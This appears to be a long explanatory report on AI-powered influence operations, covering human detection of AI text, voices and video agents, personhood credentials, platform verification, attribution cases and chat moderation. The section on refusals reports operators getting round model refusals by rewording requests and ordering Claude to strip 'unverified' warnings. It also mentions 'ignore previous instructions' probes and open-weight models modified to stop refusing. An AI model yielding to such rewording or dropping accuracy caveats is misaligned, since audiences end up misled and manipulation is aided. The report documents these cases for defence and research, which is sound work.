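The second figure matters as much as the first. Suppose Ruth chats with 100 strangers, ten of whom are AI-run accounts, and judges them as accurately as those players did. She would suspect about five of the ten AI-run accounts and about 30 of the 90 people, so six out of seven of her suspects would be people. She would probably be less suspicious in her town's group than the players were in a game about spotting machines, but then she would also miss more of the AI-run accounts.

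Many more people have tried a shorter version. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. They guessed correctly which it was in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of those against a bot.

Reading a whole discussion doesn't seem to make it much easier to tell people from AI. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real group discussions with AI-simulated ones and chose the real one 61 per cent of the time. They did worse with simulations from Llama 3 than with those from GPT-4o. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, so an operator faking consensus could run it on their own hardware and produce a plausible conversation among invented users without the developer seeing the prompts.

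### Recognising a cloned voice

Most tests of cloned voices use short recordings, not conversations. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service, using two short recordings of each. When listeners heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, they thought both were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two different people who sounded alike.

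A second group heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and people did better on longer clips and unscripted speech, which suggests that a conversation would give them more evidence.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, likewise found that clones can sound as real as human voices. But they had removed breaths from all the recordings and chosen human recordings without stutters or hesitations. This made the comparison fair in one sense but also removed some of the features that distinguish people from machines in ordinary talk.

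Those features seem to matter a great deal. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to recorded dialogues, mostly under a minute long, and judged whether one of the speakers was human. They judged nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to be human only 7 to 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for real people speaking Chinese. The systems' answers made sense, but their rhythm was too regular and they lacked breathing sounds and fillers such as "um". Familiarity with AI did help here, as the most familiar listeners were right 79 per cent of the time and the least familiar 64 per cent.

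Listening for emotion is a risky way to check whether a speaker is human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a small study of voices in scam calls, people often took expressive AI voices for human and restrained human voices for AI. A frightened resident who reads a prepared statement in a flat voice could easily be mistaken for AI.

None of this research shows whether someone would notice during a live call that a friend's voice had been cloned. The listeners in the cloning studies didn't know the speakers, and Li and colleagues tested how well the systems conversed, not how well they copied a particular person. A short threat may also be over before the listener has time to doubt it. Ruth would have only one sentence to judge if a caller who sounded like her sister told her to stay away from Thursday's meeting and hung up.

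### Video calls

A convincing live AI speaker is harder to produce when it has a face. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paid 200 people to join a video call without telling them that the other party was an AI agent with a synthetic face and voice. The agents had instructions to present themselves as human. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent of participants said they had realised this was an AI within ten seconds, and 1 per cent said they never had.

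The true figures are probably less encouraging, because the researchers asked how long it had taken people to realise they were talking to an AI. This question told participants that the speaker was an AI, and some may not have wanted to admit that they had missed it. Still, many could say what had revealed the agent, most often unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expression. The avatars were stock characters from two companies, so these results don't show how well people would detect a copy of someone they know.

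Software did worse than the participants said they had done. Barrington and colleagues ran existing detectors on the recordings and reported equal error rates, the error rate when a detector is set to flag humans wrongly as often as it misses AI. On one company's avatars, the best text detector had an equal error rate of 8 per cent, the best audio detector 23 per cent and the best video detector 33 per cent. The same text detector had a rate of 23 per cent on the other company's avatars. Text detectors also had the advantage of long samples, averaging nearly a thousand words per agent, which they would lack in a comment thread.

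An error rate of 23 per cent is far too high for screening ordinary calls. If 10 of 1,000 callers were AI, the detector would flag about eight of them, along with about 228 humans. Most detectors work on finished recordings rather than live calls, as Barrington, Cooper and Farid point out, and monitoring every call in real time would create a privacy problem.

### Questions and puzzles

People trying to detect a machine tend to ask the wrong questions. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk about the other party's day or job, and half included questions about feelings, opinions or humour. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Models can describe falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face because their training data includes many descriptions of both.

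Turing imagined that a questioner might set chess or arithmetic problems. Only 12 per cent of players tested knowledge or reasoning, and such tests would no longer work as Turing expected, because a model's answers are now more likely to show too much knowledge than too little. Players who judged someone to be human because of a gap in that person's knowledge were right unusually often.

The most accurate players typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions. But few people tried this, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the method itself helped or the people who used it were better judges in general. A real neighbour who received a line of nonsense from Ruth would also be puzzled at best, and she couldn't tell from an odd or irritated answer whether a person had written it.

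Websites have long used an automatic test called a CAPTCHA, in which a visitor reads distorted letters or picks out photographs of traffic lights. Image-recognition software can now solve many of these puzzles, and people with poor eyesight often can't. A CAPTCHA also checks for a human only at the moment it is solved, so somebody could solve one when opening Tom's account and let the model do all the talking afterwards.

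### Response times

Timing can expose an AI system that doesn't imitate human pacing. Pasted text, for example, reaches the platform all at once, without the pauses and corrections of typing. To find bots, Reddit looks at how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot.

A normal delay before replying is weak evidence that a speaker is human, however. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each AI message, with longer delays for longer messages. The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit usually replied after about 15 minutes, because a researcher read each comment first. Fast or pasted text can also come from an honest person who dictates, uses translation software, or drafts comments in another program.

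Speech leaves less room for delay. English speakers typically leave about a quarter of a second between turns, whereas the agents in Barrington and colleagues' video calls took 3.79 seconds on average to reply. The agents also spoke about 46 per cent more words than the humans in the same speaking time. But only 6.6 per cent of the participants' explanations mentioned timing, perhaps because people are used to bad internet connections. Better engineering could also shorten the delay, and some of the agents' replies already came almost immediately.

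### Challenges during a call

A challenge is a request to do something that a real person can do easily and a synthetic face or voice may do badly. It might be to turn sideways or hold a hand in front of the face on a video call, or to hum or whisper on a voice call. The person who made the request, or a detector, then checks for glitches. This should work better than waiting for a mistake in ordinary conversation, but the error rates above come from calls without challenges, so they don't measure how much better. Each challenge also depends on a weakness that developers of synthetic faces and voices are trying to fix for ordinary commercial reasons.

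Some checks don't depend on such weaknesses. Ruth could agree on a code word with her sister, or hang up and call back on the number she already has. These checks confirm who is speaking, which is what Ruth wants to know when a call seems to come from family, but they wouldn't help her with Tom, whom she has never met.

Companies have also begun to sell checks for calls. World, co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, issues a digital proof called World ID to people it has scanned in person. It has brought World ID to Zoom, according to Hale (2026), in *Zoom can now tell you for sure that the person you're speaking*, and to banks, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. A real person on a call could still read out a model's answers, even if the check can show "for sure" that they aren't a deepfake, as Hale's headline claims.

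### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is a real person, without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, a proposal from a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, set two main requirements. An issuer should give each person only one credential, and nobody should be able to trace or connect the places where that person uses it. In outline:

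1. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, confirms that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
2. The person's phone stores a secret that goes with the credential.
3. When the person joins a platform, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without sending the secret or the person's name.
4. The platform checks the proof and opens an account.

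The proof in the third step is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. McConvey (2026) reports in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* that World has released free software for making these proofs on phones, for both identity and age checks.

To stop someone from using one credential for many accounts, the phone can combine its secret with the platform's name to produce a code. Suppose Ruth's code is 4471 on the site that hosts her town's group and 9026 on a dating site. If she tries to open a second account in the town's group, her phone produces 4471 again and the site can refuse. Because the codes differ between sites, the two sites would find no match if they compared their records. If one person ran the accounts of Tom and his three friends, all four would have the same code, so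 the platform could tell that they belonged to one person without learning who it was.

The codes protect only the proof itself. If Ruth gives both sites the same email address, they can connect her accounts through that.

### Other ways to check

Few platforms use anything this elaborate. The usual alternatives differ in what they prove and what people have to give up:

| Check | What it shows | Does it limit accounts per person? | What the person gives up |
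|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Someone can receive messages at that number | Weakly, since one person can have several numbers | A number that can connect their accounts on different sites |
| Passkey or Face ID | Someone unlocked a device | No | Very little, as the check takes place on the device |
| Identity document | A named person exists | Yes, if the checker looks for duplicates | Their legal name, and often a photograph |
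| World ID | World has scanned this person | Yes, within World's own system | A biometric scan at enrolment |
| Small fee | Someone paid | Only by making each account cost more | Money and payment details |

A fee works best against large networks with small budgets. In October 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post. A thousand accounts would cost $1,000 a year, well below the $6,400 that the Russian operation behind the International Burke Institute spent on advertisements. Meta's paid badge cost $12 a month at its launch in 2023, according to MacRumors' *Facebook Announces $12/Month 'Meta Verified' Subscription Service* (2023), so badges for a thousand accounts would have cost $12,000 a month. Badges for four accounts like Tom's would have cost $48 a month, which hardly matters to an operator who wants to influence a planning decision.

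Fees can also reward the people they are meant to stop. Meta's subscription gave subscribers more prominence in search, comments and recommendations. A blue check helped the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread.

A biometric scan is the strongest way to limit how many accounts one person can open, because people can't easily change physical features such as their eyes. For the same reason, someone whose biometric data leaks can't replace it as they would a password.

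### What platforms ask for

Reddit chose to check only accounts that look suspicious. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Permitted automated accounts get a label. If an ordinary account shows signs of automation, Reddit can ask whoever runs it to verify that they are human, and may restrict the account if they fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks would use passkeys and Face ID at first, and that Reddit was considering World ID.

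Huffman wanted outside tools that "keep a distance between verification and Reddit itself", so that Reddit would not learn a user's real identity and the company doing the check would not learn the username (Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*). In some countries and US states, the law may require a government document instead.

This policy protects privacy well but limits operators only a little. A passkey shows that somebody touched a phone, and one person could do that for a dozen accounts. The policy probably wouldn't have stopped the Zurich experiment, because a researcher could have unlocked a phone whenever Reddit asked. It should do more against unattended agents running hundreds of accounts.

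Meta has gone further towards checking everyone, though the check is optional so far. In July, *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) announced a free badge for people who record a short video selfie that matches their existing profile photos. They must be at least 18 and have no record of fraud or inauthentic behaviour. The badge appears on profiles and in Groups, Marketplace and Dating, and Meta plans to add it to posts in feeds. In selected regions, Meta also sells an older badge, Meta Verified, which requires a government document that matches the profile's name and photograph.

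In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge* (2026), David Babbs and Raoul Stewardson of the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet criticise the free badge for comparing two things the user supplied, with no independent source. They add that Meta has stated no limit on how many accounts one face can verify, has not explained how it would keep out synthetic identities, and has published nothing on how it will handle the data. Without a limit per face, the badge could make a false crowd more convincing. One person might verify all four accounts that agree with Tom, and Ruth would see four badges.

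British law may force platforms to be more specific. It requires the largest ones to offer adults identity verification and a way to filter out unverified users. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was consulting until October 2026 on how they should do this. Babbs and Stewardson say Ofcom's draft guidance is so flexible that Facebook Verified would arguably satisfy much of it.

### Sold, lent and stolen credentials

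Operators already buy accounts, as IntelEye did with 10,000, so they would presumably buy verified ones too. Credentials would still raise the price. If each person can have only one account on a platform, an operator who wants 1,000 accounts needs credentials from 1,000 people. At a hypothetical $20 per borrowed credential, that would cost $20,000. Allowing five accounts per person, so that people can separate work and private life, would cut the cost to $4,000.

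A strict limit also gives people a reason not to sell their credentials, since they would lose their own access to that platform. But this won't deter someone who never uses the platform. Issuers can make credentials expire, and platforms can ask for occasional face scans, which makes a stolen or rented credential less useful. Each scan has to tell a live face from a synthetic one, though, and will sometimes get this wrong.

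Limits on accounts per person would help least against operations with many staff. The Chinese campaigns against critics that OpenAI described used hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. With one account per person, they would have had far fewer accounts, but still enough to surround a single dissident. A government that issues credentials could also issue them to people who don't exist. Platforms would have to decide which governments to trust, and rejecting a country's credentials would make it harder for its honest citizens to take part.

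### Verified people who post AI text

A credential shows that a person holds an account, but not who writes its posts. Reddit allows people to use AI to write posts and comments, although moderators of individual communities can set their own rules. This protects honest users, but it also means a verified user could have a model argue with another user all evening.

Supporters of credentials can reply that one verified Tom is much less of a problem than four. Synthetic consensus depends on people counting the same operator several times, and a limit per person prevents that. The limit does far less about persuasion by a single account or a threatening private message. Credentials might even have helped the MEK-linked operators who posed as a real activist, because if they had controlled an account with his badge, his contacts would have had one more reason to trust it.

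World's system now covers AI agents as well as people. If platforms accept agents that carry a person's credential, a badge will no longer mean that a human is speaking. It could still mean that some human is answerable for what the agent does, and that nobody can run a thousand agents under different names. Such a badge would have helped Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer who never learned who ran the agent that attacked him, only if the system allowed someone to identify the operator after serious abuse.

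### People who can't or won't verify

Every check excludes some people. A resident without a passport can't scan one, a sixteen-year-old can't get Facebook's badge, and some people live far from any place that offers an in-person scan. The British *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to give particular weight to verification that vulnerable adults are likely to be able to use. Letting people choose between several issuers would help, but it would also weaken the limit on accounts, because someone who qualifies with three issuers could get three credentials.

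Checking identity documents poses a different risk to people who need anonymity, because it gives a company a record linking their real names to their accounts. Anyone trying to find out who wrote something could use that record, and a Uyghur journalist abroad, for example, may have relatives whom the authorities could punish. A personhood credential is designed to avoid creating that link, so the journalist could post under an invented name and still prove that a real person was behind the account. This protection depends on the software, the phone and the issuer, and a frightened person may not be willing to trust all three.

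The same mathematics lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. If the council issued credentials to residents, Ruth's neighbours could comment anonymously while proving that they lived in the town. This would expose Tom unless his operator lived there or borrowed a resident's credential. The scheme would also exclude people who work on the street but live elsewhere.

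Making verification optional doesn't fully protect those who refuse it. If most of Ruth's neighbours turned on a filter for unverified accounts, someone without a badge could still post, but hardly anyone would see their posts. Labelling unverified posts instead of hiding them would be gentler, though readers might come to treat a missing badge as a sign of a bot.

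## How are operations traced and cut off at the source?

Investigators trace an operation by connecting its accounts and websites to a person or organisation, using evidence such as hosting records, prompts, leaked documents and tips. An AI developer that finds an operator among its customers can ban them and share what it knows with other companies. Much of this depends on the developer reading the operator's prompts, which it can't do when the operator runs an open-weight model privately.

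### From a text to a name

Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. It is easy to confuse with showing that a machine wrote a text or that one operator controls several accounts. A detector might show that a model wrote Tom's comments on the bus lane, and login records might show that one phone runs all four accounts, but Ruth still wouldn't know whether the phone belonged to a bus company, a councillor's nephew or an advertising agency.

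Even a platform's private records often don't identify who is behind an operation. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta explains that internet addresses, login patterns and devices could make Twitter confident that a network was working from China, but did not always establish who ran it, whether the Chinese government directed it, or what it was trying to achieve.

People can also mistake what a genuine signal measures. After Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex in October 2026, posts on X claimed the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and Britain's Reform UK. According to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, the most cited chart showed a fall in automated traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from software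 that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. Accounts in AfD-related communities posted 40,365 times on Sunday 11 October, only 4 per cent less than a week earlier. Their Sunday total had recently risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent.

### Where the names come from

Some of the best evidence comes from operators' own files. Anthropic found a document that one operator had reused across hundreds of Claude sessions. It set out a plan to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide, and listed senior United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials as the intended recipients of the work. The operator also paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. Although the operator had designed the operation to be untraceable, Anthropic linked it to UAE government officials with high confidence.

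The language an operation uses can suggest which country its operators come from, but rarely who employs them. The Russian operators who promoted the fake International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But an article on the institute's website referred to Germany's "traffic-light coalition" government as "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so someone had probably machine-translated the text from Russian or a related language. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the ChatGPT accounts very likely came from Russia. It could not determine how their users were connected with a handful of real people in Israel who may also have represented the institute.

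Leaks and tips can help identify who is behind an operation when technical evidence does not. Anthropic linked a surveillance platform to the company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, and the platform's features closely matched a brochure that journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to write pro-Russian radio material. The project's reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved.

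### An advertising agency with 70 news sites

Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence to trace about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, the French advertising agency:

1. **Registration.** Somebody in France registered the sites' domain names within ten weeks in mid-2025.
2. **Hosting.** The sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, or installation of the software that served them. An identifier for that deployment tied the network to one Claude account.
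3. **Accounts.** The operator had created most of the network's fake commenting accounts on X, more than 250 in all, in June and July 2025, when the sites were being set up.
4. **Timing.** On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.
5. **Prompts.** The operator required every article in the same data format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links. Some prompts had Claude rewrite one story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

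The evidence that one operator controlled the sites is very strong, because independent newspapers don't share a deployment, invented reporters and a Claude account. Some of this evidence would be weak alone, since thousands of unrelated sites share hosting companies and real newspapers often publish the same agency story within minutes of each other.

Anthropic has published less about how it linked the account to the company, and its report contains no reply from LKM. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for that link, though a developer's customer records may well be enough to establish it.

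Identifying LKM also does not reveal who paid for the articles, since hiring an agency helps conceal the client. The sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them supporting its government's position. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

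Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, meaning before the sites had built a real audience, though they had already published thousands of articles. Its report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least 11 weeks after the burst of articles in September.

### Operators who named their employers

Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so three Iranian operators used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location. In their conversations with Claude, however, they repeatedly named their institutions and roles. One worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, under Iran's culture ministry. Another belonged to the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third worked for the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

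These operators had little obvious reason to lie to Claude about their jobs, because they wanted it to write plans and manuals for their institutions and had to tell it whom the documents were for. Anthropic also found institutional branding in document footers and used public sources to check the roles of the people involved. At Bina, public sources and account data pointed to a director-level official. The operator from the culture ministry's organisation wrote that cultural attachés abroad ought "not to be the narrator, but the director", so that state messages would seem to come from independent voices.

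The Kenyan operator who requested batches of fifty tweets revealed less. OpenAI had noticed an offender returning to its service and alerted Anthropic, which then found the activity on Claude. The operator used the same template to promote shops under the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer", which suggests a marketing business. The political tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was falling apart.

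Anthropic considers a link with Kenya's ruling coalition plausible, but found no evidence of government involvement and could not identify the organisation responsible. The same prompts could have come from a party employee, a paid marketer or an enthusiastic supporter.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American data centres and energy. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes X's statement, which summarised those accounts' claims about electricity prices and the power grid. X also showed example posts, including AI-generated cartoons.

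That is evidence of what the accounts posted, but not of who ran them. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, how many people saw the posts, or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. Axios' headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), therefore went much further than X's evidence.

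Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, looked for the posts himself by searching an archive of material from suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following. Linvill's search could have missed accounts that never used the hashtag, so it doesn't establish what the rest of the 200 did. But his finding fits his remark in June that "we haven't found much" in the search for a coordinated Chinese effort, quoted in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

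The best evidence of a Chinese connection came from OpenAI, which had exposed in June what looks like the same campaign. TechSpot noticed that at least two of X's example images had appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill considers the two sets of posts clearly connected. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes the campaign to a team that likely worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team had uploaded to ChatGPT a document describing how to influence public opinion and set up accounts that platforms would not detect. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

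OpenAI and the companies of X's owner, Elon Musk, depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. The reports may still be true, but that interest makes outside checks more important. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that August, 61 per cent of people opposed new data centres in their area. DiResta warns that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts into 200,000, which makes it easier to dismiss real opponents as Chinese bots.

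Twitter used to let outsiders check such findings. In October 2022 it gave researchers the posts of six networks, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta and her colleagues found that 84 per cent of the 705,864 tweets had received no likes. The same kind of data for the bot farm on X would show whether the other 199,800 accounts were running political campaigns or doing something else, such as selling cryptocurrency.

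### Confidence and reach

A word such as "likely" describes how probable a conclusion is, while a confidence level describes how good the evidence for it is. Companies use both, and their reports can be precise about one part of an operation and vague about another:

| Operation | Who was behind it | Stated certainty | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UAE government officials | High confidence | Whether the material reached its intended readers |
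| French news sites | LKM Company | No level given | The customers |
| Approaches to informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low confidence | Whether state security ran it directly |
| Kenyan tweets | One person | Link to the ruling coalition "plausible" | The person's identity and any employer |
| US data-centre campaign | A private Chinese technology company | Likely | Which company and clients |
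| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | Very likely | Their connection with people in Israel |
| X's bot farm | Chinese operators | Suspected | The operators, their aims and their reach |

The Breakout Scale rates how far an operation spread, regardless of who ran it. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. Category Two operations have limited spread to other platforms or communities, and Category Three operations reach several communities on several platforms. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its material, Category Five when celebrities amplify it, and Category Six when it prompts a policy response or a call for violence.

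Anthropic put the Central African operation in Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI also found a second Chinese campaign, which criticised American tariffs, and put it in Category One.

Companies don't always apply the scale consistently. The Malaysian election platform and the Bangladeshi livestreams both used several platforms without any sign of a wider audience, but Anthropic put the first in Category Two and the second in Category Three. A high category also doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. DiResta similarly writes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

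### When models refuse

Models are most likely to refuse when a request is openly harmful. The Central African operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. In another case, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. But it did write comments about data centres for the same operators, because complaining about an electricity bill is ordinary.

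Operators often reworded a request until it looked harmless. The Central African operator used Claude to score radio staff on criteria that included politics, and to recommend whom to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. The company behind the Malaysian platform negotiated milder wording after refusals. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

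A refusal can still help investigators if the user comes back. About two weeks after ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report listed hashtags, which OpenAI used to find the posts on X and other sites. Hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the most popular image OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. According to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. If OpenAI had banned the user at the first refusal, it would not have received the report, although waiting also gives an operator more time to use the model.

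Refusals would be unlikely to stop Tom, because an honest father of two might ask for help with the same comment about loading bays. A model might refuse to write a threat to Ruth, but it would probably write a friendly message asking whether hers is the shop by the bridge.

### Detection and bans

Because a single prompt can seem harmless, developers also look for patterns across a user's activity. Anthropic builds detectors around what it calls behavioural signatures. It doesn't describe them in detail, but software could recognise patterns like the Kenyan operator's batches of exactly fifty tweets or LKM's fixed article format. Of Anthropic's nine influence cases, seven began with its own monitoring or investigations and two with outside tips.

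Once Anthropic identifies an operation, it bans the accounts, but the operator may soon return. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind them to open more. Other operators disguised their location or reached Claude through third-party services. An operator banned from one model can also try another.

Attribution lets a platform act against the company behind fake accounts, rather than only remove the accounts as they appear. In 2024 Meta banned the Israeli firm Stoic, whose fake accounts had posed as Jewish students and African Americans, and sent it a letter demanding that it stop (Michigan Public, 2024).

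### Sharing indicators

An indicator is a detail that helps another company recognise the same operation, such as a domain name, an account name or an internet address. For LKM, Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites and their X accounts, along with the deployment identifier. Another company could search its own records for these without seeing any prompts.

Sharing information worked in the Kenyan case, but it depends on the recipient acting on it. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, found that accounts Meta had identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X. DiResta also cites a Washington Post report from early 2024 that X had mostly stopped taking part in the industry's information exchanges about such networks.

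DiResta finds it remarkable that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report on the data-centre campaign and X's announcement. But X may have acted well before its announcement. The accounts Linvill found had posted only in January, and only two or three times each before X suspended them.

Indicators work better for websites and public posts than for live conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic can search the web for text that their models produced and so find the account that posted it, but they can't search private messages this way. If an operator used Claude to write to Ruth, Anthropic might have the text and the platform might have the account, but neither company would necessarily know that the two were connected.

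### Open-weight models

When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, the model's developer can't see the prompts or ban the operator. The operator can also modify the model so that it stops refusing requests. An operator who rents such a model from a hosting company may leave records there, but the company may not be looking for influence operations.

Private models would have hindered tracing more in some cases than in others. If LKM had used one, investigators could still have studied the domain names, the shared hosting and the three-minute burst of articles, but they would not have had the link to a Claude account. The Iranian cases would have been much harder to trace, because the operators named their employers in conversations with Claude. The Kenyan tweets would still have been visible on X, but investigators would not have seen the instructions to make them look spontaneous.

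OpenAI learned that Chinese operators were running the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own systems only because one operator also used ChatGPT to edit reports. A more careful operator would have used the private models for editing too. Developers' published cases therefore probably over-represent operators who are careless or who prefer commercial models. Investigators outside these companies can still trace the others, as US intelligence agencies and independent experts did with the agents linked to IntelEye and to groups in China and Iran.

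### A shared observatory

The evidence is scattered among developers, platforms, journalists and researchers. Schroeder and colleagues propose bringing it together through an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions that would agree on common standards of evidence. Companies would supply narrowly defined data that protected users' privacy, and approved researchers would analyse it in a secure environment. Reports from journalists, civil society and whistleblowers would supplement the technical data.

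In serious cases involving several countries, an impartial international body would assess the claims and publish verified reports. Regulators could then use these reports to justify enforcement or economic sanctions. An observatory with access to X's data could have established what the 200,000 accounts were doing without anyone having to trust X or OpenAI.

The observatory's political independence would be hard to secure. Schroeder and colleagues describe it as a network of independent groups but call on governments to launch it. They acknowledge that politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation and may not want anyone to investigate their campaigns. A government could also use the observatory's findings selectively against its opponents. A verified report that wrongly described a grassroots campaign as foreign could do more damage than a platform's mistaken ban.

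American experience suggests that even a modest effort to pass tips to platforms would attract political attacks. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which studied false claims about the 2020 US election. She writes that a State Department centre sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, that the partnership considered nine worth passing to platforms, and that the platforms ignored some of what it sent. Critics still called this censorship by proxy. The centre later lost its funding, and the Stanford Internet Observatory closed under what DiResta describes as political pressure. She is defending her own work, but the closures show that such institutions can easily be shut down.

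An observatory would also need companies to cooperate, and X has become less willing to share data since 2022. The observatory could not recover prompts from private models, and it would probably concentrate on national elections and large networks, so it might miss a small local operation, such as four accounts arguing about a bus lane.

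## What can platforms and users do during an attack?

Moderators can stop a crude flood of messages within seconds by restricting who may post, but this also shuts out genuine newcomers. Such restrictions work less well against persuasion, because a patient operator's accounts can meet most entry requirements. Restrictions on a public chat also don't stop threats sent privately. Removing a whole network of accounts usually takes much longer, and its operators often return. Corrections can help the audience, but many people will have seen the original claim first.

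### Slowing or closing a chat

Slow mode makes every account wait between messages. It works against distraction when a few accounts post constantly, and it only mildly inconveniences genuine users. It would have done little about the 2021 hate raids on Twitch, because most of the bots posted only once.

A follower-only or subscriber-only chat keeps out accounts that have just arrived, so it can stop a flood or a burst of threats. It would not stop Tom from persuading people if his operator had joined the town's group weeks earlier. It also turns away people who might have become regulars. One streamer interviewed by Han and colleagues for *Hate Raids on Twitch* worried that viewers who met a barrier would move on to another channel.

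### Filters that hold messages

Software can also hold a suspicious message until a moderator approves it. This can keep a threat from reaching its target, but only if the software detects it. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested Twitch's filter, AutoMod, by sending more than 107,000 comments to streams that only the researchers could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful comments. In two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation, it caught only 6 or 7 per cent.

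AutoMod depended heavily on particular words. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful comments it had missed, it caught all of them. When they disguised offensive terms with changes such as odd spelling or extra spaces, the share it caught fell as low as 4 per cent. Yet at the strictest setting it held 98.5 per cent of a small set of harmless statements that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people, including "All LGBTQ people should live freely". A streamer who turns the filter up during a raid may therefore block messages from viewers who are trying to support her.

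A language model can write a threat without any slurs. The stranger's message asking Ruth whether hers is the shop by the bridge contains nothing that a filter that relies on slurs would catch. AutoMod also judged each message separately, so it would probably miss a threat that became clear only over several polite messages. In one comparison, open-weight language models given Twitch's rules caught 72 to 86 per cent of hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24 per cent. A platform would still have to run such a model fast enough for live chat. The tests ended in January 2025, and Twitch may have improved its filter since then.

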